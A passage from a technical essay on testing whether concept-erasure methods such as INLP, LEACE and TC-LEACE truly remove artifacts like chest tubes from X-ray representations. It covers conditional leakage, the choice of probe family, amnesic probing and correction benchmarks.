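| No pneumothorax | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Always answering "no tube" is right for 110 images, so the majority baseline is 55%. A probe that uses only the diagnosis and answers "tube" for every pneumothorax is right for 80 + 90 images, or 85%. Its log loss is 0.60 bits per image, against 0.99 for the baseline. By the usual measure this is 30 points of leakage, even though the probe has no information about the tubes beyond what the diagnosis implies.

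In practice, a probe that relies on the diagnosis has to infer it from the representation. If it infers the diagnosis correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to tubes, it detects tubes with 78% accuracy. A score between 55% and 85% is ambiguous. A score reliably above 85%, the accuracy a perfect diagnosis would give, means that the layer contains information about the tube beyond the diagnosis. A lower score doesn't rule this out, because a probe that detects a faint trace of the tube and nothing about the diagnosis might score 70%.

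### Why a probe uses the diagnosis when it doesn't have to

A probe trained to detect the tube may also use the diagnosis, even when the tube itself is easy to read. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under conditions chosen to favour the probe. In their setting, some units encode only the artifact, others encode only the task, and the artifact units alone allow a linear probe to classify every training example correctly. The probe is the linear classifier with the largest margin, which is the distance between its boundary and the nearest example. A linear support vector machine is trained to find this boundary, and logistic regression approaches it on such data if training continues long enough. The probe still gives weight to the task units if, among the examples nearest the boundary, those units can separate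 the examples with the artifact from those without it.

Four invented images show why. The first unit responds to tubes and the second to pneumothorax.

| Image | Representation | Distance from boundary, tube unit only | Distance from boundary, both units | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, faint tube | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| No pneumothorax, obvious tube | (3, −1) | 3 | 1.41 | (2, −2) |
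| No pneumothorax, a cable that resembles a tube | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1.41 | (0, 0) |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | (−3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 | (−2, 2) |

A probe that reads only the tube unit classifies all four images correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both units equally also classifies all four correctly, but with a margin of 1.41, so training favors it. The diagnosis helps because it correctly indicates whether there is a tube in the two difficult cases, the faint tube and the cable, even though the diagnosis and the tube are uncorrelated across the four images.

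The last column shows the result of projecting out this probe's direction. Before the projection, a classifier that reads only the second unit diagnoses every image correctly and ignores tubes. Afterwards, two of the images have a score of zero. A new image with pneumothorax and an obvious tube moves from (3, 1) to (1, −1), and the classifier labels it healthy. The projection has made the classifier sensitive to tubes. A second round of projection would delete everything that remains.

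Kumar and colleagues prove the general version for INLP, which deletes one probe's direction after another. The first round mixes artifact and task features, or damages only the task features, and later rounds can't undo this. Enough rounds can destroy all the information in the representation. Estimating the direction within one class, as P-ClArC's users do, avoids the problem in the example because the two pneumothorax images differ only in the tube unit, so a support vector machine trained on them finds the tube direction exactly.

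The experiments drop the proof's assumption of a frozen layer with neatly separated features. They use three real text datasets and one synthetic dataset. In MultiNLI, the network decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and the artifact is the presence of negation words such as "never". In the two Twitter tasks, the attributes to remove are gender and race. Kumar and colleagues varied how often the task label and the artifact label agreed, from half the examples to nearly all. They began with "clean" classifiers, trained on examples that all had the same artifact label, so INLP should have had nothing to remove.

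INLP damaged these classifiers anyway. On MultiNLI, it eventually reduced accuracy to random guessing at every nonzero level of correlation. On the Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In the synthetic task, the network had to detect number words, and the artifact was sentence length. When the task and artifact labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy began to drop at round 27 of INLP. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than it had before INLP started.

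This also undermines amnesic probing, a popular way of interpreting probes. In this method, researchers delete a property with INLP and, if the network's accuracy falls, conclude that the network was using the property. Here, accuracy fell for classifiers that were not using the property.

Training a network against a probe had a related weakness. On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy on negation fell only to about the rate at which the two labels agreed, which corresponds to the 85% in the table of 200 X-rays. A probe would score about that well if the network had removed negation perfectly and kept the task. But the network had not removed it, because its answers still got worse on examples where the usual correlation was reversed. Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can have the same accuracy on representations with and without the artifact, and that training can produce the one with the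 artifact because it has a larger margin on the task.

### How equal averages can hide the tube

The correlation also affects LEACE, even though LEACE doesn't train a probing classifier, which Kumar and colleagues blame for the problem. LEACE deletes the difference between the average representations of images with and without a tube. In the table of 200 X-rays, 89% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, against 18% of the others, so this difference contains about 71% of the effect of pneumothorax as well as the effect of the tube. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* works out the consequences.

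Suppose a linear score for pneumothorax averages 10 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest, with or without a tube. The 90 images with a tube then average 8.9, and the 110 without one average 1.8. Linear guarding requires these averages to be equal. If the eraser keeps the difference of 10 between the diagnoses, it must lower the score of images with a tube by 7.1 relative to the others.

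| Average score after erasure | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| No pneumothorax | 0 | −7.1 |
| Pneumothorax | 10 | 2.9 |

Both groups now average 1.8, and a linear probe trained on all 200 images gains nothing from the score. But among patients with pneumothorax, the average is 2.9 with a tube and 10 without, so someone who knows the diagnosis can now use the score to look for the tube. Previously, the score contained no information beyond the diagnosis. The treated patients' scores have also moved close to those of healthy people.

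No other linear eraser can avoid this. If a score has the same average with and without a tube within each diagnosis, its overall averages with and without a tube differ by 0.71 times the gap between its averages for the two diagnoses. They can be equal only if that gap is zero, which makes the score useless for diagnosis. The paper extends the argument to full independence, so it applies to nonlinear erasers too. A representation that is independent of the tube but still contains information about the diagnosis must also contain information about the tube among patients who share a diagnosis.

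The paper uses "imputation" for what can be inferred about the artifact from the diagnosis alone, and "conditional leakage" for what the representation adds among images with the same diagnosis. An audit of all the images mixes the two, so it can understate or overstate conditional leakage. After LEACE, overall leakage can be low while conditional leakage is high. The original score, which was 0 for healthy lungs and 10 for collapsed ones, had the opposite pattern. A probe using that score could detect tubes with up to 85% accuracy across all the images, but within each diagnosis it would do no better than guessing the most common answer.

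### Chest tubes in 19,237 X-rays

The paper's main experiment uses CANDID-PTX, a collection from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand in which experts outlined the chest tubes by hand. In the paper's privacy setting, a hospital wants to share representations for diagnosing pneumothorax without revealing who has had a tube, since that is treatment history. An engineer who wants to remove a shortcut faces the same statistical problem.

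Of the images, 3,196 have pneumothorax, 1,423 have a tube, and 1,253 have both, so a tube is present in 39% of the images with pneumothorax and 1% of the rest. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because most images have no tube even when pneumothorax is present. The best guess from the diagnosis is therefore always "no tube", the same as the majority baseline. The paper instead uses AUC, which compares pairs of images, one with a tube and one without. Ranking images by diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.886. If a representation contains no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no probe can exceed this figure, which the paper calls the imputation ceiling.

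To measure conditional leakage, the paper compares only images with the same diagnosis, so the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of 0.5. Same-diagnosis pairs make up about a fifth of the pairs counted in the overall AUC.

The representations came from three frozen networks, each with 768 units. RAD-DINO was trained on chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP on biomedical images and text, and DINOv2 on general images. The researchers fitted each eraser on one set of patients, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. The probes were logistic regression and an MLP with hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. The researchers also gave both probes the true diagnosis to measure conditional leakage.

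They compared LEACE with a new version, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE). For each diagnosis, TC-LEACE computes the difference between the average representations of images with and without a tube, then deletes the two resulting directions in a single edit. Fitting it requires tube and diagnosis labels, but the same edit is applied to every new image without either label. After the edit, the averages with and without a tube are equal within each diagnosis on the images used for fitting.

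These are the AUCs for RAD-DINO:

| Measure | No eraser | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, better of the two probes | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passes two common audits. A linear probe trained and tested on the images used to fit the eraser scores exactly 0.5, as LEACE's theorem guarantees. On new patients, the probes reach an AUC of 0.804 across all images, which is below the ceiling of 0.886, so the representation seems to reveal less about tubes than the diagnosis does. But the probes still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771. Shuffled tube labels almost never gave more than 0.578, so the 0.771 is not noise.

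The 0.804 isn't a good estimate of how well the whole representation predicts tubes either. After LEACE, an MLP trained only to diagnose pneumothorax, without tube labels, distinguished images with tubes from those without at an AUC of 0.880, so it detected tubes through the diagnosis. The probes trained to find tubes did worse, probably because they had only about 200 images with tubes to learn from.

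An audit of all the images would also lead to the wrong choice of eraser. It measures higher leakage for TC-LEACE than for the other eraser, 0.857 against 0.804, although the two leak nearly the same amount within each diagnosis. The gap appears because TC-LEACE keeps the diagnosis readable, and the diagnosis predicts the tube.

LEACE mainly harms linear probes. Their AUC for pneumothorax drops by 0.176 after LEACE, but by only 0.042 after TC-LEACE. The drop after LEACE is larger for treated pneumothorax than for untreated. When a linear probe compares treated pneumothorax with lungs that have neither condition, its AUC is about 0.95 before erasure, 0.61 after LEACE and 0.89 after TC-LEACE. For untreated pneumothorax, the AUCs are 0.886, 0.808 and 0.854. Engineers erase information about the tube to protect untreated patients, but neither eraser helped the linear probe diagnose them.

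An older method, which regresses the representations on the known tube labels and keeps the residuals, made conditional leakage worse. Steier did the same with the composition of molecules. The MLP's AUC among images with the same diagnosis rose from 0.877 to 0.944 for RAD-DINO and from 0.803 to 0.946 for BiomedCLIP. The subtraction removes the full difference between the average representations of images with and without tubes, including the part due to pneumothorax, and like Steier's it can add label information.

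### A hundred tubes in 768 dimensions

TC-LEACE's guarantee covers only the images used to fit it. The collection has 170 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and about 100 of those were available for fitting in each round, which is too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions. Among new patients without pneumothorax, logistic regression detected tubes with an AUC of 0.651 after TC-LEACE, compared with 0.608 after LEACE.

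To check whether sampling error was responsible, the researchers refitted the erasers with the probes' test images included. After TC-LEACE, logistic regression then scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses, so the guarantee held. After LEACE it still scored 0.564 and 0.530, which is the leakage expected in theory even without sampling error. Neither eraser stopped the MLP, a nonlinear probe, which scored 0.655 after TC-LEACE and 0.740 after LEACE.

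The 0.651 may underestimate the remaining leakage on new patients. The paper gives a rough formula for the tube signal that survives an inaccurate fit. For 100 positive images and 768 units, the formula predicts a difference of almost three standard deviations between the two groups, which would give a probe using the right direction an AUC of about 0.98. The paper treats this only as an upper reference, since a probe has to learn the direction from its own data. In this experiment, the probes had about 25 images with a tube and no pneumothorax to learn from.

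The same shortage affected the choice of probe. The validation data contained one to nine such images, so the researchers had to choose the probe by its score on all the images. For the other two networks, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, this sometimes selected logistic regression when the MLP was stronger. Their reported conditional AUCs after LEACE were 0.671 and 0.648, respectively, but the MLP alone reached 0.723 and 0.731.

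These results come from one artifact in one hospital's archive, and the researchers explored the data before fixing their hypotheses. They also tested four networks on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 face photographs. After LEACE, the conditional AUC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900. Most of the pairs were weakly correlated, and for those the overall and conditional AUCs were almost the same. TC-LEACE's advantage for linear probes appeared only among the strongly correlated pairs, and it was not statistically significant over all of them.

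### More erasers, the same gap

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* found similar gaps with seven erasers on four datasets. The researchers first chose settings that kept overall linear leakage below 10%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect detection. They then ran two stricter tests, one with a separate linear probe trained within each task class and one with an MLP trained on all the examples. Each cell below gives the within-class leakage, then the MLP leakage.

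| Dataset and artifact | No eraser | LEACE | Obliviator | KRaM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, background | 86 / 80 | 72 / 75 | 63 / 68 | 45 / 41 |
| Surgeons and nurses, gender | 99 / 99 | 95 / 98 | 86 / 93 | 59 / 77 |
| Tweets, dialect | 62 / 56 | 38 / 55 | 31 / 50 | 24 / 36 |
| Online comments, mentions of gender or sexuality | 52 / 43 | 33 / 36 | 24 / 21 | 23 / 11 |

For surgeons and nurses, LEACE passed the overall test, but separate linear probes within each profession still identified gender almost perfectly. A leakage of 95 on this scale is a balanced accuracy of 97.5%. Obliviator's scores look much worse than the near-baseline results its developers reported. The selection procedure may explain part of the difference, because it chose the setting with the best task performance among those that passed the linear test, which favors mild erasure.

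KRaM leaked the least, but it also removed much of the information needed for the task. On Waterbirds, a classifier trained on its output was 78.4% accurate, compared with 77.8% for always answering "landbird".

Average accuracy also understated the harm LEACE did. On Waterbirds, LEACE lowered average accuracy from 89.0% to 85.7%, but accuracy in the lowest-scoring of the four groups, which combine bird type and background, fell from 56.5% to 13.7%. The likely cause is a large shift like the one in the table of average scores, because the land or water background matched the bird type in 95% of the training images.

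The paper's own method trains a small MLP to rearrange the layer before erasure, so that deleting the artifact hurts task performance less. Adding this step before LEACE raised worst-group accuracy to 74.5% and lowered within-class leakage from 72 to 61. Leakage measured with an MLP probe rose slightly, from 75 to 79. The researchers therefore claim better task performance at the same linear leakage, but not complete removal.

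### Independence, or independence given the diagnosis?

These experiments conflict with much of the literature on what an eraser should achieve. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* and *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* both aim to make the representation fully independent of the artifact. The strongest reason for this target is that someone who receives only the representation would learn nothing about the tube, whatever probe they use and however strongly the tube correlates with the diagnosis.

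*Erasing the Wrong Thing* argues that the representation should be independent of the artifact given the task label. A hospital that shares a diagnosis has already revealed whatever the diagnosis implies about tubes. Hiding that information damages the diagnosis and doesn't remove what the representation reveals about tubes beyond the diagnosis.

Full independence limits accuracy when the artifact correlates with the task, and in the table of 200 X-rays the limit is 68%. In CANDID-PTX, the independent classifier with the fewest errors would miss about 1,100 of the 3,196 cases of pneumothorax, nearly all of them in treated patients. Independence given the diagnosis imposes no such limit. A perfect classifier satisfies it, because its answer never varies within a class.

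This makes the conditional target the better choice for an engineer removing a shortcut, who wants the network to stop using tubes and has no reason to hide that sick patients often have them. The case is weaker for privacy, because even if TC-LEACE worked perfectly, a recipient could still use the diagnosis to rank patients by how likely they are to have a tube, with an AUC of up to 0.886. The conditional target also requires images labeled for both tube and diagnosis that cover every combination, including the rare ones, and it is specific to one task.

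The engineer wants the diagnosis to stay the same when someone adds a tube to an image and changes nothing else, and neither target is quite that. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that the consequences of this condition, called counterfactual invariance, depend on what causes what in the data. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) finds that invariance implies conditional independence, but that conditional independence gives no information about how close a predictor is to being invariant.

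A unit can depend on the tube even when a probe can't detect the tube from it. Suppose a unit is 1 for patients under 60 with a tube and patients over 60 without one, and 0 for everyone else. If half the patients in every group are under 60, the unit is independent of the tube within each diagnosis. A probe on this unit would then score at chance, even though adding a tube to any X-ray would flip the unit.

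Removing the artifact completely may also remove something useful. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) considers training data rebalanced so that the label and the artifact are unrelated. In such data, a representation that is independent of the artifact given the label is also fully independent of it. The paper requires only that the artifact add nothing about the label once the representation is known, which is a weaker condition. In one of its examples, the best representation that meets this condition does at least as well as every fully independent one on all test distributions, and better on at least one. With X-rays, this could happen if a tube hid part of the lung's edge, since a network that represented the tube could allow for it. A probe would find the tube in that network, and removing the information about it would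 make the diagnosis worse.

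## Which probe family fits the use that will be made of the representation?

Whether leftover information about the tube does harm depends on what reads the layer afterwards. This suggests choosing a probe family that can express anything the later reader could do with that information.

In terms of V-information, the family has to absorb the reader, and how much that demands depends on what the reader is.

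### A head that stays as it is

If the engineer erases the tube from the last hidden layer and leaves the output layer alone, the output layer is one known function, a weighted sum *w*·*r* plus a constant, and the tube can affect the diagnosis only by changing *w*·*r*. In the worked example of P-ClArC, the tube added 3 to patient A's first unit and 4 to the second. An output layer with weights (1, 1) scores that patient 13 without the tube and 20 with it. One with weights (4, −3) gives −25 in both cases. A linear probe detects the tube equally well whichever weights are used, because the hidden layer is the same. With the second set of weights, projecting out the tube's direction wouldn't change any score.

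In a network with several possible answers, adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change the softmax output, so the tube is harmless if it shifts all the scores equally.

A linear guard may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a fixed head. In the set of 200 X-rays, the guarded score averaged only 2.9 for treated pneumothorax, so a head with a threshold of 5 would call many treated patients healthy. An engineer with a fixed head learns more from the head's weights, or from comparing its scores on images with and without a tube within each diagnosis, than from any probe.

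### Readers still to be trained

If someone will train a new linear head on the erased layer, its weights aren't known yet, so the engineer has to consider all possible weights. The linear family is the natural choice, with two adjustments. The new head will learn from diagnosis labels, so the probe should look for the tube within each diagnosis as well as over all images. In the *LEACE* experiment, refitting the profession classifier widened the gap between genders even though the representation was still guarded overall. The head will also make decisions by threshold, so the engineer should measure accuracy or AUC along with log loss. If the head has more than two possible answers, someone who sees them may recover the tube even when every linear probe on the layer fails.

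When an artifact is erased in a middle layer, all the layers above it process the edited representation, and together they can extract much more from it than a linear probe can. Delzer and Bender tried P-ClArC's projection at 13 positions in an 18-layer image network. On their simplest images, the projection worked best right after the first convolutional layer, and they then retrained everything above it. A linear probe at that position would be a poor substitute for the rest of the network.

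A probe built from the rest of the network more closely matches the layers that will use the representation. The engineer can copy the layers above the eraser, replace the diagnosis output with a tube output and train the copy on tube labels. The copy has the same architecture as the original layers and starts from weights that already compute many of the features they use. It is still only one trained probe, and like the MLPs in the *Obliviator* experiment, it may miss remaining tube information because training went badly.

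If the upper layers stay frozen, the engineer doesn't need a probe to stand in for them. Like the output layer, they are fixed, though nonlinear, and the engineer can test them by comparing their outputs on images with and without the tube. A probe is useful when the model that will use the representation hasn't been trained yet.

### Embeddings in someone else's hands

If a hospital releases the erased representations and the recipient may train any model on them, no restricted probe family covers every possible use. The recipient may have more labelled images than the hospital's engineers, and so may detect a dependence that their tests missed. The recipient may also use a classifier that the hospital never tried, including a better one developed years later. Only statistical independence covers all these cases. The representations must be independent of the tube or, if the hospital also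 shares the diagnosis, independent of the tube given the diagnosis.

Some researchers want this standard for every removal, regardless of what reads the layer. Their best argument is that the reader can change, since engineers refit heads and other teams reuse representations for unforeseen tasks. By the data-processing inequality, independence holds after every later computation on the representation, whereas an artifact hidden only from linear probes can become linearly recoverable after one nonlinear layer. Matching the probe to the current reader gives no such guarantee, so an engineer who relies on it has to test again whenever the reader changes.

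Making a representation fully independent of tubes lowers diagnostic accuracy when tubes and pneumothorax are correlated, and no finite test can confirm that the engineer has achieved it. These drawbacks are hard to justify when the goal is to remove a shortcut from a single classifier with a fixed head, because full independence protects against other classifiers that may never be built. They may be justified for a hospital that can't recall its embeddings after sharing them.

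### Probes that don't depend on the coordinates

Other researchers favor a narrower probe family, arguing that only a simple probe reveals structure that belongs to the network. The usual argument for simplicity is informal, but *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* replaces it with a criterion that a family either meets or fails.

The criterion comes from a thought experiment about two networks that give identical scores on every input. Their last hidden layers can still differ. If one network's representation is *h*, the other's could be

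$$h' = Ah+b,$$

where *A* is an invertible matrix and *b* a constant vector, because the second network's output layer can have weights and constants that compensate for the change. The paper proves that, provided the representations and the output weights both span the whole space, this is the only way the two layers can differ. Such a change is called an affine transformation. It rotates, stretches, shears and shifts the representations without losing anything.

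Since the networks behave identically, a probe family shouldn't find a property in one and miss it in the other. The paper therefore requires that for every probe *f* in the family and every affine transformation, the family also contain the probe that undoes the transformation and then applies *f*. To keep probes shallow, it also requires their scores to form a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that every score is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite list of functions.

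The only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some chosen degree and the trivial family whose scores are all zero. Degree 1 gives the linear probes. Degree 2 adds squares of activations and products of two activations, and degree 3 adds products of three. The number of coefficients grows quickly with the degree. For a layer with 512 units, a linear probe has 513 coefficients, a full quadratic probe has 131,841, and a full cubic probe has about 22.6 million.

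The paper also considers two ways to make a quadratic probe smaller. The first, limiting how many products it may use, fails the criterion because a product of two activations generally becomes a sum of many products after a change of coordinates. On a regression task, a probe restricted to the 50 products it had chosen in the original coordinates fell to an *R*² of −18.3 in new ones, while the full quadratic probe carried over almost exactly. The second builds the probe from a small number of products of two weighted sums of activations, plus a linear part. A weighted sum remains a weighted sum after the change, so these low-rank probes meet the criterion.

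Quadratic probes also worked better on real networks. Whether a verb agrees in number with its subject depends on the product of two features, as the tube did in the layer with four clusters. In the largest of three language models, a linear probe on the scores of simpler probes detected agreement with an AUC of 0.755, compared with 0.872 for a full quadratic probe and 0.955 for a low-rank one. The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly, so its extra capacity probably led to overfitting.

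Several probes from earlier sections fail the criterion. Fixed-width RBF-kernel classifiers and k-nearest neighbours fail the symmetry condition because they depend on distances, and stretching one unit a hundredfold changes which images are close together. Fixed-size MLPs meet that condition, since their first layer can absorb any affine transformation. But they don't form a finite-dimensional linear space, because adding the scores of two such MLPs generally gives a function that needs twice as many hidden units.

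The symmetry condition is useful for a removal test, but the shallowness condition is not. Stretching or mixing the units doesn't remove a tube, so if rescaling a layer changes the verdict, the change reflects the choice of scale rather than whether the tube was removed. Distance-based probes can largely avoid this problem if the representations are whitened first. After whitening, stretched or mixed copies of the same data differ only by a rotation and a shift, which leave distances unchanged.

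The shallowness condition makes sense for someone who wants to credit the network with knowing something, but in a test of removal, a polynomial probe of any degree can miss an artifact that a probe one degree higher would find. A polynomial probe of degree ℓ is a linear probe on all products of up to ℓ activations, so the theorem in *LEACE* applies to it. Such probes do no better than a constant prediction on log loss exactly when every one of those products has the same average with and without a tube. A quadratic probe therefore finds the tube in the four clusters, because the average of *x*₁*x*₂ differs. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* shows the general pattern with labels that alternate around a circle. For each *N* from 2 to 8, it builds a task on which polynomials of degree *N* − 1 score at chance and polynomials of degree *N* are right at least 98.5% of the time.

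The paper proves the symmetry only for the final layer, and says that middle layers may have weaker or richer symmetries that would allow other probes. So its case for polynomial probes is strongest at the final layer, where the network reads the representation linearly anyway.

### Does the network need what the probe finds?

All of these families measure whether the tube is present in a layer. A head with weights (4, −3) shows that the tube can be present even if the head makes no use of it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to measure use directly in *Amnesic Probing*, which introduced the deletion method that Kumar and colleagues later criticised.

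"Amnesic Probing" tested BERT, which predicts words from context, on six grammatical and semantic properties. For each property, the study ran INLP on the representations until linear classifiers scored within a point of the majority baseline, then passed the result to the word-prediction layer. Because any large edit can hurt predictions, the study also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, an easy task because the words were visible in the input.

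| Property | Linear probe before deletion (%) | Directions deleted | Word prediction after deletion (%) | Word prediction after random deletion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
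| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can find but that word prediction may not depend on. A linear probe finds the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 59.3%, yet deleting that information doesn't hurt word prediction when the word is visible to the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needs them at the end. When they hid the word to be predicted, deleting the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one point.

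The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. Word prediction accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage would have happened whatever the directions encoded. Across all six properties, probe accuracy and the damage from deletion were nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value. Six properties are too few to establish much, though, and the result for phrase boundaries supports the argument better than the correlation does.

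Elazar and colleagues also tested whether INLP deletes other information along with the property. They gave the true labels back to the network as extra inputs, retrained the final layer and checked whether word prediction recovered. Accuracy rose to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, and they conclude that in the second case INLP had removed unrelated features too.

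This control would mislead an engineer who applied it to tubes. The tube label alone gives the right diagnosis for 170 of the 200 X-rays. Suppose a classifier never used the tube, and INLP destroyed the lung features the classifier did use, as Kumar and colleagues showed can happen. Giving back the tube labels would restore accuracy to 85%, and the engineer would conclude that the classifier had relied on the tube.

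Elazar and colleagues also state that a network can't be using a property if a probe scores at chance on it. That holds only if the probe family includes the kind of function that later extracts the property from the representation. In the four clusters, for example, the layers above a middle layer could use the same-sign rule even though every linear probe stays at the log-loss baseline.

### Judging a correction by the answers

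Deleting the tube and watching overall accuracy is a poor test of a correction, because a successful correction may lower accuracy on the archive if the shortcut helps there. The engineer instead has to change only the tube, as researchers did with colour when they tinted melanoma images red, or score images with and without the artifact separately within each class.

Delzer and Bender did the second for several correction methods, including two from the ClArC family. They trained one network on each of nine datasets, eight of which had only 1,000 images for training and validation. In the "symmetric" versions, the artifact appeared in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. In the "asymmetric" versions, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. One synthetic dataset, Squares, has classes that depend on the brightness of a small square, and its artifact is the background. On Squares,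 the uncorrected network scored 97.5% on validation images that shared the bias, but 51.1% on balanced test images and 1.8% in the worst of the four groups.

Besides P-ClArC, they tested RR-ClArC, which doesn't delete the artifact. It retrains the network with a penalty on

$$\big(\nabla_a f(a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

the square of the rate at which the output *f* changes as the representation *a* moves along the artifact direction *v*. (The full version also weights the classes.) For a linear head the gradient is *w*, so the penalty is (*w*·*v*)², and it measures use rather than presence. A third method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains only the final layer on a small set in which all four groups are the same size.

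Each table cell gives the average accuracy over the four groups, then the accuracy in the worst group. The correction methods had access to the true artifact labels.

| Dataset and artifact | Uncorrected | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 |
| Squares, background, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 |
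| Smiling faces, watermark, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 |
| Smiling faces, watermark, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 |
| Blond hair, gender, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 |
| Blond hair, gender, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 |
| Breast tissue, hospital's stain colour, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 |
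| Breast tissue, hospital's stain colour, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 |
| Ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 |

P-ClArC raised the average on all nine datasets, by between 0.9 and 27.5 points. RR-ClArC did better than P-ClArC on eight, but on asymmetric breast tissue it did slightly worse than no correction. Neither method made the networks dependable. After P-ClArC, the network for asymmetric watermarked faces classified only 14.3% of its worst group correctly.

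The most consistent method was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which had the highest average on six datasets. It edits each image just enough to flip the network's answer, then asks an expert (here, a second network trained on unbiased data) whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the edit has exposed a shortcut, and the edited image goes into the training set with its original label. The share of edits that the expert accepts as real class changes also measures the network's use of shortcuts, and computing it doesn't require artifact labels.

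The ClArC results were noisy. In most datasets the validation set had only two images in each minority group, so accuracy there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the follicles, validation selected a P-ClArC model that scored 76.6%, while an otherwise identical model that estimated the artifact direction differently would have scored 81.1%. RR-ClArC was especially fragile. When labels from an automatic clustering method replaced the true ones, its average on the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

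Delzer and Bender judged the corrections by group accuracies, and on Squares also by plotting the network's answer for every combination of square and background brightness. Their main text reports no probe trained on the corrected layers, so the 14.3% is hard to interpret. The projection may have missed part of the watermark's trace, which the later layers then used, or it may have removed the watermark and left a network that had never learned to recognise a smile. A probe on the projected layer would help to distinguish the two. Some of P-ClArC's gains may also come from the retraining after the projection rather than from the erasure.

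DFR doesn't change the layers below the last one, so even without running a probe, we know its score on those layers would be exactly the same before and after the correction. Measured by leakage, DFR would show no improvement, yet the DFR column shows that worst-group accuracy on the follicles rose from 48.1% to 70.8%.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measured both robustness and detectability, although for other erasers. On Waterbirds, its rearrangement step before LEACE greatly improved worst-group accuracy but left the background at least as easy for an MLP probe to detect, so someone given the representations could still recover the background.

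## How should a removal test be run and reported?

Before training any probes, an engineer who wants to report that they no longer detect the tube should write down that claim. The claim should specify the layer, the kinds of probe, the largest acceptable leakage, the patients it covers, and whether the probe may be given the diagnosis. A claim written afterwards tends to fit whatever the probes happened to miss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* fixed its splits, attacks, hypotheses and pass marks in advance, and held out 80% of the people in the CelebA face dataset until the main experiment.

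The test itself has seven steps:

1. Divide the patients into three groups. Fit the eraser on one, train and tune the probes on another, and score them on the last.
2. Train probes of rising capacity on the same images, and tune each of them.
3. Confirm that every probe finds the tube in the original layer.
4. Run the same probes on networks that had no reason to rely on tubes.
5. Work out the smallest leakage that the test images can reveal.
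6. Allow for the number of probes tried.
7. Shuffle the labels to find out what luck alone produces.

### Three groups of patients

The eraser needs its own group because its guarantee covers only the images used to fit it. In the CelebA experiments, linear probes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the images used to fit LEACE. On new people, they averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the network, and MLPs averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The probes need separate training and test groups because they can memorise their training images. Every image of a patient has to stay in one group.

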